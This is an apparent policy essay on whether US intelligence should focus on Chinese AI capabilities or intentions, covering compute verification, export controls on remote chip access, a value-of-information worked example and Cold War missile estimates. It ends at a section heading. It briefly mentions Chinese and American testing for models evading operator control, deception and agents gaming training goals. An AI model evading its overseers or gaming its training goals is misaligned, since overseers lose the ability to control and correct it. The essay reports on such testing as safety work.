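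Tests of published models also have limits. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of its capabilities are often very inaccurate. Extra work on intentions is useful only if analysts can learn something about them. Agencies may know little about Xi's view of AI because they haven't tried hard enough, or because outsiders can find out very little.

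### The same chips, different timelines

Forecasts of Chinese capabilities also depend on intentions, because the same chips can be used to train models or to run services. Suppose China has a million advanced chips, and training a particular frontier model takes 1.2 million chip-months (a chip-month is one chip working for one month). Training would take two months if Beijing assigned 600,000 chips to it, but a year if Beijing assigned 100,000 and used the rest to run services for factories, hospitals and shops. These figures are invented, and in practice training doesn't speed up in exact proportion to the number of chips. But the ten-month difference is about as large as the whole American lead in some of the estimates above.

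An analyst who counted the chips perfectly could therefore be badly wrong about when the model would be ready. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write that Beijing has focused on getting AI into the wider economy, through its AI+ Initiative and policies to supply computing power to firms of all sizes. If so, China's progress towards AGI could be much slower than you would expect from its stock of chips.

Beijing could change its mind and move many of those chips to training. Someone who puts capabilities first would say analysts should therefore plan around the total. Analysts could instead give two forecasts, one for China's current aims and another for a decision to race. If the forecasts were 30 months and 12 months, officials would know they had at least a year after such a decision, provided American agencies noticed it quickly. Officials who had only the 12-month forecast might act as if Beijing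 had already decided to race.

Better information about capabilities would also help analysts understand China's intentions. If they knew how China divided its chips between training and everyday services, they would learn something about its aims.

### Changes of mind, successors and American conduct

The usual objection to relying on intentions is that leaders change their minds, as von Kluck did. Jervis accepted this, writing that even leaders committed to the existing order cannot bind themselves or their successors to it. If the United States slowed down because it trusted Xi's fear of AI, his successor could take over the same chips, models and engineers without sharing that fear. No inspection system could rule this out either.

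How serious this is depends on what Washington would be giving up. Intelligence about China's current leaders is much more useful for deciding whether to delay training a new model by six months than for deciding whether to let China buy chips that it could use for years. The first decision requires a judgement about what Chinese leaders will do in the next six months or so, while the second requires one about whoever will be in charge years from now.

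The case for putting intentions first also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Jervis argued that a country that can survive being cheated has time to wait and see what its rival does. He gave the example of the American argument over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States had a large enough margin of safety to be out of danger even if the Soviets got ahead. Supporters thought catastrophe would be almost certain if the Soviets got the bomb first.

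Disagreements about racing to AGI are often about this same question. If being a few months behind in AI would be unpleasant but bearable, Washington can take a chance on Chinese restraint and change course if it is wrong. But if the first country to build AGI could dominate all the others, relying on a judgement about Xi's sincerity would be dangerous. How much room for error Washington has is mostly a question about capabilities, so those who put intentions first still need information about capabilities.

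Another objection is that China's intentions depend on what the United States does, so an analyst may be unable to say whether China will race without knowing what the president will do. But it is still useful to know how China would respond, because the president can decide what the United States does. If Beijing would race in any case, American restraint wouldn't prevent a race. If Beijing would hold back as long as Washington did, restraint could prevent one. If Beijing would treat American restraint as a chance to get ahead, restraint could allow China to take the lead.

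Chinese leaders may not know how they would respond to an offer they haven't received, which makes their intention hard to discover. Jervis suggested splitting a large bargain into a series of small ones, so that each side can see whether the other has kept its part and loses little if it hasn't. For example, the two governments could start by telling each other about serious AI accidents, and go on to joint safety tests only if the reports proved honest.

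Cooperating step by step would give Washington some evidence of how Beijing responds, though a government that planned to cheat could behave well until the stakes were high enough. It would also take time. If each step took six months and AGI were two years away, the two governments could complete only four before it arrived.

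## The case for policies that need neither answer

Good security around an American laboratory's model files makes them harder to steal whether China is two months behind or two years, and whether or not Xi fears AI. A hotline to Beijing for use after an accident would also be useful in every case. If Washington's best policies are all like this, better intelligence about Chinese chips or Xi's fears would not change any decision, and neither subject would deserve priority.

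### Safety in parallel

Matt Sheehan calls his version of this approach "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. He studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, and published his plan in July 2026, two months after Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to start an official dialogue on AI.

Under the plan, each country first tests its own models and sets rules for them because it thinks its security requires it, whatever the other country does. Sheehan expects these domestic decisions to matter more than anything the two governments agree on, and he treats a binding agreement as a bonus.

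The two countries then exchange some of what they learn, such as warnings about new threats and ways to test for dangerous abilities. They might compare tests of whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade its operator's control. Experts could discuss less sensitive subjects in unofficial talks. Sheehan thinks Americans have something to learn too, because Chinese regulators already run a mandatory system for registering and testing models, though he doesn't want the United States to copy the censorship that comes with it.

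Each government also learns from the exchanges what the other is doing about safety. Leaders who know nothing about the other country's testing will assume that it does none and is racing ahead. If a Chinese official says his government takes a risk "very seriously", the Americans can ask how it tests for that risk instead of taking his word for it. His answers will usually show whether anyone has done the testing. Sheehan wants each side to become confident that the other understands the dangers, which doesn't require trusting its intentions.

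He would not let Beijing trade safety work for looser chip controls, because he thinks half-hearted safety work done as a concession would fail. If a trade is all Chinese officials want, he says, the Americans should walk away. To follow that advice, they would have to judge Chinese intentions, but only what the officials want from the talks, which should be easier to discover than what Xi would sacrifice to prevent a catastrophe.

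Xiao Qian, deputy director of a centre for security studies at Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes a similar case in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). She suggests that the two governments start with misuse by criminals and terrorists, for instance by listing kinds of critical infrastructure to protect from AI-enabled cyberattacks. She also suggests that a joint technical group could compare methods for testing advanced models and reporting incidents, and that the governments could work together to protect children from AI.

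Xiao also worries that one country could mistake the other's accident for an attack. If a faulty Chinese system broke into an American power company's network, officials might have only hours to decide whether Beijing had ordered the intrusion. She proposes that relevant agencies in each country name emergency contacts, who could later become part of a more formal crisis system.

Xiao and Sheehan differ over the conditions for talks. Xiao thinks progress would be easier if neither government imposed new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting. She isn't asking Washington to repeal its chip controls, but an official who wanted to tighten them quickly would still see the delay as a concession. She also criticises Beijing for not saying publicly what it wants from the dialogue.

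### How verification replaces sincerity

Under Sheehan's plan, either government could stop its safety work at any time. A binding limit would require more of both governments, but verification could let them accept one without trusting each other.

Take a ban on very large training runs. A government that breaks it gains an important advantage only if its secret project gets far enough ahead before the other government can catch it and respond. The honest country is reasonably safe if

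detection time + response time < time the secret project needs.

Suppose a secret project needs 12 months to produce a dangerous lead. If inspectors discover it after three months and the other country needs four months to restart its own work, that country has five months to spare. If the discovery takes nine months, the response comes a month too late. Early detection therefore leaves even a government that wants to cheat with little reason to try.

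Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, compare a world without verification to the prisoner's dilemma. They say new ways of checking missiles helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible. McGuire attributes the treaty to Gorbachev's conclusion that he couldn't afford the arms race. Both explanations could be right, because a government that wants to stop racing still has to show its rival that it has stopped.

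Verification can also be informative when it fails. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that governments could presume a country has broken the agreement if it refuses to cooperate with inspectors, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation.

### What inspectors could check

Inspectors would first have to find the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites can find most data centres with the equivalent of at least 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. A site that size draws about ten megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same sort of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

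Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a government could hide data centres of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the largest would be difficult to conceal. They estimate that a serious effort to trace the owners of the 20 million advanced AI chips made so far would leave about a million unaccounted for.

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they could cut the power and check that it stays off. This could enforce a complete halt, but most proposed agreements would let data centres run existing models while banning some kinds of training. Harack and colleagues judge that governments can't verify such rules today but probably could after five years of serious effort. They expect rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain hard to verify even then.

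*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a laboratory test in which a sensor clamped to a single chip's power supply recorded the electrical pattern of permitted work, and software flagged anything that looked different. The software caught all 188 complete episodes in which hidden training alternated with permitted work, usually within seconds. But an operator who secretly ran training during the first recording could teach the software to accept it, and might then cheat undetected. Catching a hostile government running hundreds of thousands of chips would be much harder.

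Another idea is to build metering chips, which record how much computing they do. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews 20 hardware methods and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. He cites an estimate that metering chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into wide use, or five and a half to eight years in total.

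Methods that rely on people could start sooner than the technical methods, which could probably be evaded until much more research is done. Baker and colleagues describe whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff as relatively simple and having strong precedents, and national intelligence agencies already exist. How well these methods work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

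Limits on AI research would be harder to check than limits on training. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), developers came up with about half of the new methods in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 using less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no way to find every group of chips that small. The later stages of research are easier to detect because researchers need more chips to confirm that an idea works at full scale.

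### What Chinese laboratories do

Washington could also study what Chinese laboratories do in practice to test and secure their models. This includes whether staff check for dangerous abilities before a release, who can stop the release, how well the laboratory guards its model files, and whether anyone monitors its AI agents as they work.

A laboratory's practices are distinct from its capabilities and intentions. Two laboratories could have equally good models and equally worried managers, but only one might notice an agent breaking into another company's network.

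Officials could act on this information. If a Chinese laboratory secured a powerful model poorly, they could prepare for criminals to steal it, or propose shared security standards. If the laboratory had no test for whether the model could help someone make biological weapons, officials would know which testing methods to discuss.

A written policy isn't enough to show good practice, even in the West. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced plans for managing the risks of their most capable models. It cites a study of earlier voluntary promises, which found that companies were least committed to securing model weights. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that several leading Western developers had published fuller plans, but these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear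 authority to make decisions.

Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a set of safety commitments in December 2024, and five more signed an updated version the following July, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). It is harder to find out what they do in private. In *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for 'frontier risks', source says* (2025), the South China Morning Post cited an unnamed source who said that DeepSeek tests its models for frontier risks, but Chinese companies did not publish such results.

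CAICT, a state-backed institute, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in 2025 and rated nine of them medium risk. But most of its reported results don't name the models, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* points out. In February 2026 the institute added tests for deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. That autumn the newsletter also reported a new safety department at ByteDance and work at DeepSeek on stopping agents from gaming their training goals.

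Analysts could start by finding out which tests CAICT runs and whether a bad result has ever delayed a release. A delay would also be some evidence of sincerity, because it costs the company money. A writer on the forum LessWrong argues in *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* that binding safety rules at home would make Beijing's calls for cooperation more credible.

But a laboratory's practices can get worse quickly if it starts to race. They also matter mostly for accidents, theft and misuse by outsiders. A laboratory with excellent controls could still build a cyberweapon if Beijing ordered one.

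### Where the answers still matter

Helping a rival make its AI safer can also make that AI more capable. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives the example of a test for hacking ability, which a developer could also use to train a model to hack. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues 2025) compares four areas of joint work and rates verification research and shared protocols as less challenging than shared infrastructure and evaluations. Even joint work on verification could let a rival hide a flaw in the tools and later use it to cheat, although developing the tools in the open would make this harder.

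Sheehan puts a high value on exchanging tests for dangerous abilities, and would share a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. But safer models may also encourage people to take more risks with them. If the technique cut accidents per task by 25 percent but led the Chinese military to use AI for twice as many dangerous tasks, total accidents would rise by half. According to RAND, American officials had a similar worry about Pakistan's nuclear weapons. They had given the Soviet Union locks that prevent unauthorised use, but feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons closer to launch if it could control them better. RAND prefers to discuss subjects such as incident reporting, which reveal fewer technical secrets.

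Verification needs a partner that will admit inspectors. Without its rival's permission, a government can learn roughly how many chips and power stations the rival has, but Harack and colleagues say it can't reliably find out what the chips are doing. Washington would also have to accept Chinese checks on American data centres, including some that do secret work. The National Institute for Public Policy argues that China has taken the benefits of trade agreements while using its national power to block enforcement. Inspectors could notice within days that they had been locked out, whereas trade disputes can last for years. Such early warning would limit the harm from a broken agreement, but it wouldn't persuade Beijing to sign one. That depends on Beijing's intentions, which Washington could partly learn by making an offer.

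Most policies that can be adopted without either answer impose little burden. Before ordering a more burdensome one, such as a six-month delay to a release, officials would need to know the size of the gap between US and Chinese capabilities, and Sheehan's plan doesn't specify how long to wait.

Timelines also matter for verification. If Chinese laboratories could build AGI in three years, chips designed to enforce a limit would arrive too late, because they take at least five and a half years to develop and install. Washington would have to rely on whistleblowers, inspectors and switching off data centres, or try to gain time with a temporary halt.

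## Which facts would change a US decision

Washington could try to quantify how much it would gain from knowing the size of the capability gap, or from knowing whether Beijing is sincere. The engineer Ronald Howard set out the method in 1966. He imagined a clairvoyant who always knows the truth, and asked how much someone facing a decision should pay for an answer.

The person first works out the expected payoff of each choice, which is the average of its possible results, weighted by how likely they are. Without the clairvoyant, he takes the choice with the best average. With the clairvoyant, he hears the answer first and can make a different choice for each answer. The average result of those choices is the expected payoff of deciding with the answer, and

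value of information = expected payoff of choosing after the answer − expected payoff of the best choice without it.

An answer that changes no choice therefore has no value by this measure. The measure leaves out the resources needed to get the answer and any harm from sharing it.

The value of information needs a further adjustment for people who dislike risk. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* describes two versions for them, the increase in their expected utility and the most they should be willing to pay for the information. The example below uses the first, so its points already reflect how much a president would dread the worst outcomes.

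### A president with three options

Suppose a president can race, slow American development alone, or agree to a mutual limit with China. Suppose also that Chinese laboratories have a 50 percent chance of being near the American frontier and a 50 percent chance of being far behind it, and that there is a 30 percent chance Beijing is sincere, regardless of the gap. These numbers are invented to show how the method works.

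| US choice | Near, sincere (15%) | Near, insincere (35%) | Far, sincere (15%) | Far, insincere (35%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 40 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 45 |
| Slow alone | 20 | 20 | 70 | 70 | 45 |
| Mutual limit | 80 | 30 | 80 | 30 | 45 |

Racing goes slightly better if China is far behind, because American laboratories have less reason to hurry. Slowing down unilaterally goes very well if the US has a long lead, because it can use the time to work on safety, but badly if the lead is short. A limit agreed with China goes well only if Beijing sincerely intends to keep it.

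The three averages are equal, so they give the president no reason to prefer one option over another. Racing is worth (40 + 50) ÷ 2 = 45, slowing alone (20 + 70) ÷ 2 = 45, and the limit 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 30 = 45.

Now suppose he learns the size of the gap but nothing new about sincerity. If China is near, his best choice is the limit, which is still worth 45. If China is far behind, he slows down alone and gets 70. The average is (45 + 70) ÷ 2 = 57.5, so learning the gap's size is worth 57.5 − 45 = 12.5.

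If he learns instead whether Beijing is sincere, he signs the limit if it is and gets 80. If it isn't, he races or slows down alone, and either is worth 45 because he still doesn't know the gap. The average is 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 45 = 55.5, so learning whether Beijing is sincere is worth 10.5.

If the president learns both facts, he can take the best result in each column: 80, 40, 80 and 70. The average is 0.15 × 80 + 0.35 × 40 + 0.15 × 80 + 0.35 × 70 = 62.5, so both facts together are worth 17.5 points. This is less than the sum of their separate values, 12.5 + 10.5 = 23, because the facts partly overlap. If China is far behind and Beijing is sincere, for instance, either fact alone is enough to get him a good result. Learning about sincerity adds only 5 points once he knows the gap, and learning the gap adds 7 once he knows about sincerity. An agency that has already answered one of the questions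 should use these smaller numbers when deciding where to put more analysts.

McGuire expects Beijing to negotiate seriously only once it is far enough behind. If he is right, a report on how far behind China is would also be evidence about how Beijing would behave in negotiations.

### Changing the assumptions

Suppose the president initially puts the chance that Beijing is sincere at 60 percent. The limit is now worth 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 30 = 60, well ahead of the other two choices, so he would sign it without more intelligence. If he could learn whether Beijing is sincere, his average result would be 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 45 = 66, a gain of 6. If he could learn the gap instead, he would slow down alone if China is far behind, which is worth 70, and otherwise sign the limit, which is worth 60. His average result would be 65, a gain of 5.

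Both facts have lost about half their value or more, and sincerity is now worth slightly more than the gap. Bickel's *Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information* reports a related result for choices between accepting and rejecting something. If the whole range of possible payoffs shifts up or down, perfect information is worth most when the two options look equally good. Information helps a president less when he already has a clear favourite, because most of what he could learn would only confirm his choice.

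Verification can also remove the value of learning whether Beijing is sincere. Suppose the chance of sincerity is again 30 percent, and inspectors can catch cheating early enough to raise the result of a limit with an insincere Beijing from 30 to 45. The limit is then worth 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 45 = 55.5, so the president signs it. Learning that Beijing was insincere would give him no reason to change his mind, because his other choices are also worth 45. Learning the size of the gap is still worth 7.25, because he would slow down alone for 70 if China were far behind and sign the limit for 55.5 if it were near, an average of 62.75.

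The inspectors have raised the president's expected payoff from 45 to 55.5, the same gain a perfect source on sincerity would have given. Knowing whether Beijing is sincere still helps a little when the president also knows the gap, because if China is far behind, slowing down alone is better than a limit with an insincere Beijing but worse than one with a sincere Beijing. Knowing both facts is worth 8.75, 1.5 more than knowing the gap alone.

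Real sources also make mistakes. Suppose that in the starting case, the source on the gap is right 85 percent of the time, whether China is near or far behind. Half of this source's reports will put China far behind. After such a report, slowing down alone is worth 0.85 × 70 + 0.15 × 20 = 62.5. After a report that China is near, the president signs the limit, which is worth 45. The average is 53.75, so the source is worth 8.75, compared with 12.5 for a source who is always right.

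A source on sincerity who is right 70 percent of the time is worth much less. This source will correctly call Beijing sincere 0.3 × 0.7 = 21 percent of the time and wrongly call it sincere 0.7 × 0.3 = 21 percent of the time. Beijing will therefore be called sincere 42 percent of the time, and the chance that it is sincere after such a report is only 50 percent. The limit is then worth 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 30 = 55. After the opposite report, the president falls back on a choice worth 45. The average is 0.42 × 55 + 0.58 × 45 = 49.2, so the source is worth 4.2. This source would have to be right about 92 percent of the time to be worth as much as the source on the gap.

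The same source can be worth nothing. If the president starts out 60 percent sure that Beijing is sincere, a report that it isn't lowers that to about 39 percent. Signing the limit is then worth about 50, still more than the 45 for not signing, so he signs whatever the source reports. Knowing for certain whether Beijing is sincere would be worth 6 points to him.

Some people would reject the payoffs themselves. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025), of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, say the current course of AI development will probably lead to human extinction. They favour an internationally agreed halt. Anyone who scored racing and slowing alone below 30 in every column would always choose the mutual limit, and neither fact about China would change that choice. A breakthrough in controlling advanced AI might, but agencies watching China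 are unlikely to find one.

### Five decisions

The table below applies the same test to five decisions Washington faces. In the last column, the reasons in the first two rows come from officials, those in the next two from outside experts, and those in the final row from McGuire, a former official.

| Decision | Fact most likely to reverse it | Reason given in public |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | How much compute China gains from American chips, and how soon it could replace them | Capability: stopping Chinese companies from getting around existing limits |
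| Pace of US development | The size of the gap | Capability: winning the race |
| Laboratory security | Neither the gap nor sincerity | Capability: keeping powerful models from terrorists |
| Incident channel | Whether Beijing would answer in a crisis | Neither: avoiding a mistaken response to an accident |
| Mutual limit | Sincerity, unless inspectors can check compliance | Intention: Beijing's bad faith in earlier talks |

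President Trump has said that whoever wins the AI race "wins", according to CBN's *Nvidia CEO Resigns as Spying Scandal Shows China Intends to Win*. An official who believes this needs to know whether the United States is winning, and by how much. A long enough lead might persuade even them to accept a delay. Barnett and Scher list how to measure the American lead among the research questions that need work before any national AI project. They also ask how the people running such a project could tell that it had become too dangerous to continue, which they couldn't learn from an accurate estimate of the lead.

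News about the gap can also affect decisions other than how fast to go. In July 2026, after releases by the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Alibaba, the American lead seemed to have shrunk from months to weeks, according to *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026). This is much shorter than the six months to a year McGuire gave in September. Chow, whose newspaper belongs to Alibaba, lists three questions this raised in Washington, none of them about whether to slow down: how tightly to control access to the best American models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models in the United States, and how to get other countries to adopt American AI.

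Barnett and Scher want research on how laboratories can protect model files, both for a future halt and for a world in which governments largely leave AI companies alone. But they point out that if the United States and China rely on threats of sabotage, laboratories would need enough security to keep out terrorists, but not so much that the two governments couldn't see and disrupt each other's projects. The right amount of security could therefore depend on which strategy Washington chooses.

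An incident channel would be cheap, but Beijing might refuse to answer during a crisis or use the channel to mislead. Chinese officials have still been willing to discuss AI during a dispute over chips. Days after the United States tightened its controls in November 2026, the Chinese account of a summit in Shenzhen included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

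The mutual limit is the only one of the five for which sincerity about catastrophic risk is the most useful fact.

### Renting chips abroad

The newest export control is the Commerce Department's rule of 16 November 2026 on overseas data centres. Chinese companies couldn't lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but they apparently could rent time on them in countries such as Malaysia, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now says its 2023 rules already prohibited this, which surprised many of the companies involved.

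Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in certain countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of how fast chips can do arithmetic. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), or about 330 of its newer ones, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. The rule adds together the capacity of linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting the work between buildings.

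Satellites would be little help in enforcing this. Koopmanschap and Barten found that satellites can detect most sites with the equivalent of at least 10,000 H100s, more than 13 times the threshold. The rule instead relies on exporters to keep records of how data centres check their customers. If a data centre can't or won't say who owns its customers, the exporter has to resolve the problem before going ahead, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

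Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where US officials think diversion is more likely. It exempts American companies that file monthly reports, and chips that only run commercial recommendation systems. A Chinese shopping app, for example, could still rent chips abroad to suggest products after notifying BIS.

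The official reason for the rule is about capability. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says companies shouldn't be able to get around existing limits by renting computing power in other countries. It doesn't discuss what China wants the chips for or whether Beijing fears AI. But the rule reflects an earlier judgement about intentions, because it applies only to companies from Macau and 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It wouldn't apply to a British company renting the same chips in the same building.

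The most useful fact for this rule would be how much of their training Chinese laboratories do on rented chips. If they do most of it that way, the rule could slow them down considerably. If they do very little, the rule will mainly inconvenience data centres and cost American companies sales.

Ten months earlier, in January, the Bureau of Industry and Security had loosened another control. It stopped presuming that it would deny licenses to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China, and began to consider each application individually, according to its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Under a condition published in the Federal Register, shipments of any such chip to China and Macau cannot exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States.

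According to Caputo and Curi (2026) in *Scoop*, Nvidia argues that selling China less powerful chips keeps it dependent on the United States and stops it from developing its own. Whether this is true depends on how fast Chinese factories could replace Nvidia's chips and on what Beijing intends. If Beijing is determined to replace American chips regardless, selling them will only give China more compute in the meantime. Officials considering the argument therefore need to know about Chinese industrial policy, which is a question about intentions but not about catastrophic risk.

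### Whether officials act on what they learn

Unlike the president in the example, real administrations sometimes don't change course when the facts justify it, as the months before the November rule suggest.

Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Scoop* that White House and intelligence officials had been pressing Commerce since the autumn of 2025 to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it. Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out computing power, and US officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. In May 2026 senior officials received a classified memo about Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, and his relationship with a Megaspeed executive whom US intelligence suspected of being a Chinese agent.

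Caputo and Curi, relying on six unnamed sources, report that Trump approved action against suspected chip diversion in May, in August and on 5 November. They write that on the last occasion Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick left the Oval Office and offered to "develop some options and come back". Nothing had happened when they published their story six days later.

Much of this is disputed. Commerce denies that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confronted Lutnick over Megaspeed, and Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing, according to IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer*. By 12 November, the Justice Department had not concluded that the executive was a spy, and US officials disagreed about how strong the evidence was, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Resigns Amid Spy Allegations Involving Alice Huang* (2026). Beijing denies that she is a spy. Weak evidence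 can be a good reason to wait, but the sources attribute a different reason to Lutnick.

They say he feared a trade war, which is also a prediction about Chinese intentions. The other officials disagreed, arguing that China was already doing what he warned about. Trump later suggested that Lutnick may have wanted to avoid a "blow up" with China and said he understood both sides, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. Better intelligence on how Beijing would retaliate might have done more to settle this argument than a more accurate chip count.

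The rule gave Washington a chance to find out how China would respond. China's foreign ministry promised "necessary measures", but two days after the rule came out, Xi greeted Trump with a hug at the airport in Shenzhen. China could still retaliate, and its trade truce with the United States was due to expire on 10 January.

Business interests may also have mattered. Nvidia had lobbied hard to sell H200 chips to China. Curi and Caputo cite a New York Times report that a senior Commerce official abruptly stopped an investigation into Megaspeed after Nvidia intervened. Commerce had not added any companies to the Entity List in more than a year, according to Business Today's *Nvidia row*, although other agencies had urged it to.

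Domestic politics can also produce tighter controls. The House of Representatives passed a bill on remote access to chips in January 2026, and an analyst quoted by The Straits Times expected Democrats in the new Congress to push for stricter controls. Rush Doshi, a China adviser in the Biden White House, thinks the controversy over Huang led to the November rule, which came out four days after Huang resigned. But *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*, in Tom's Hardware, had already reported that industry might see such a rule as soon as September. Officials may have drafted the rule because of what they knew about chips, and the controversy may have given them the political support to publish it.

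BIS also announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen a BIS rule that BIS didn't write. The officials who wanted to act seem to have bypassed the department that had been delaying them.

This is only one case, and much of the account comes from officials on one side of the argument. It concerns intelligence about companies and chips, so it gives little idea of how a president would treat a report that Xi privately feared losing control of AI. It does show that intelligence can reach the president and win his approval but still have no effect for months.

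Which fact matters more depends partly on which policies Washington would actually adopt, because politics can rule out some of the president's choices in advance. In the starting case of the worked example, suppose Congress would never accept a mutual limit. Learning about sincerity is then worth nothing, but learning the gap is worth 10, because racing still yields 40 if China is near and slowing down yields 70 if it is far behind. If instead the president could sign a limit but never slow down alone, learning about sincerity would still be worth 10.5, but learning the gap would be worth only 2.5.

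The value of intelligence also depends on whether officials are willing to act on good news. Suppose the United States will race unless new intelligence changes the president's mind. If he learns that China is far behind, slowing down raises his payoff from 50 to 70. If he learns that it is near, signing a limit raises his payoff from 40 to 45. The two cases are equally likely, so the good news accounts for 10 of the 12.5 points he gains on average from learning the gap. Learning about Beijing's sincerity helps only if Beijing turns out to be sincere, because otherwise he has no reason to stop racing. An administration that acted only on alarming reports about China would gain nothing from learning about sincerity and at most 2.5 points from learning the gap. It would gain those points only by seeking a limit, and an alarmed administration would probably be more inclined to race harder.

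## How past estimates of capabilities and intentions turned out

The worked example used made-up accuracy rates of 85 percent for the source on the capability gap and 70 percent for the source on sincerity. Real estimates are harder to score, but governments have declassified enough for historians to compare some with what was true. Six well-known cases include mistakes about capabilities, mistakes about intentions, and several in which analysts who knew little about one relied on a guess about the other.

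### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. American officials soon worried about a "missile gap" in Moscow's favour. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter 1975), an internal CIA history, describes how the intelligence agencies tried to measure it.

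US intelligence agencies could follow Soviet missile test flights, but their spy planes had not covered large parts of the country, and by February 1960 they had found no operational launch sites. Analysts therefore based their estimates on how many missiles one or two factories could produce. That month, most agencies projected that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961, but it turned out to have four.

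| Date | Most agencies, February 1960 | Air Force, February 1960 | Most agencies, June 1961 | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 50–100 | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 100–200 | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 150–300 | 91 |

This was an error about capability, but it happened mostly because analysts missed a Soviet decision. They understood the missile itself fairly well, and in 1959 an expert panel estimated roughly the right weights for the missile and its warhead. Analysts saw Soviet engineers test it repeatedly and assumed that Moscow would deploy it widely. But the missile was enormous and its fuel couldn't stay in the tanks for long, so Soviet leaders built only a few launchers and waited for a better design.

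Washington also argued about what the agencies should estimate. In January 1960 Defense Secretary Thomas Gates said there was no missile gap, because analysts now looked at what the Soviets intended to do rather than what they could do. Senator Lyndon Johnson held a hearing to find out why the method had changed. The CIA's director, Allen Dulles, answered that his analysts also had better evidence. The 1959 panel, for example, had expected 20 to 30 more Soviet tests by that July but found that only 15 had taken place by August, which didn't look like a crash programme. Considering Soviet intentions seems to have made the estimate more accurate, though it was still far off.

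The Air Force thought Moscow wanted decisive superiority over the United States, and its projections were higher. When launch sites didn't turn up, it thought the other agencies just weren't finding the evidence, though CIA analysts estimated that a force of 500 missiles could require as many as 500,000 construction workers, who would be hard to hide. By August 1960 the agencies disagreed so much that the new estimate had 36 dissenting footnotes. Parkinson and Potter say these footnotes served the short-term interests of the individual military services.

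Satellites, which first returned usable photographs that same month, ended the argument. In the spring of 1961 a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, also told British and American officers that the missile gap was a hoax. That September the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), as published by the Office of the Historian, shows that the Air Force still estimated about 50. One of the Air Force's four reasons was that Moscow's "current aggressive foreign policy indicates a substantial ICBM capability."

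In September, the agencies also made a new forecast of 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963. The actual number was 91. Once analysts had photographs of launch sites that took around two years to build, they could predict this capability quite well almost two years ahead.

### Missiles in Cuba

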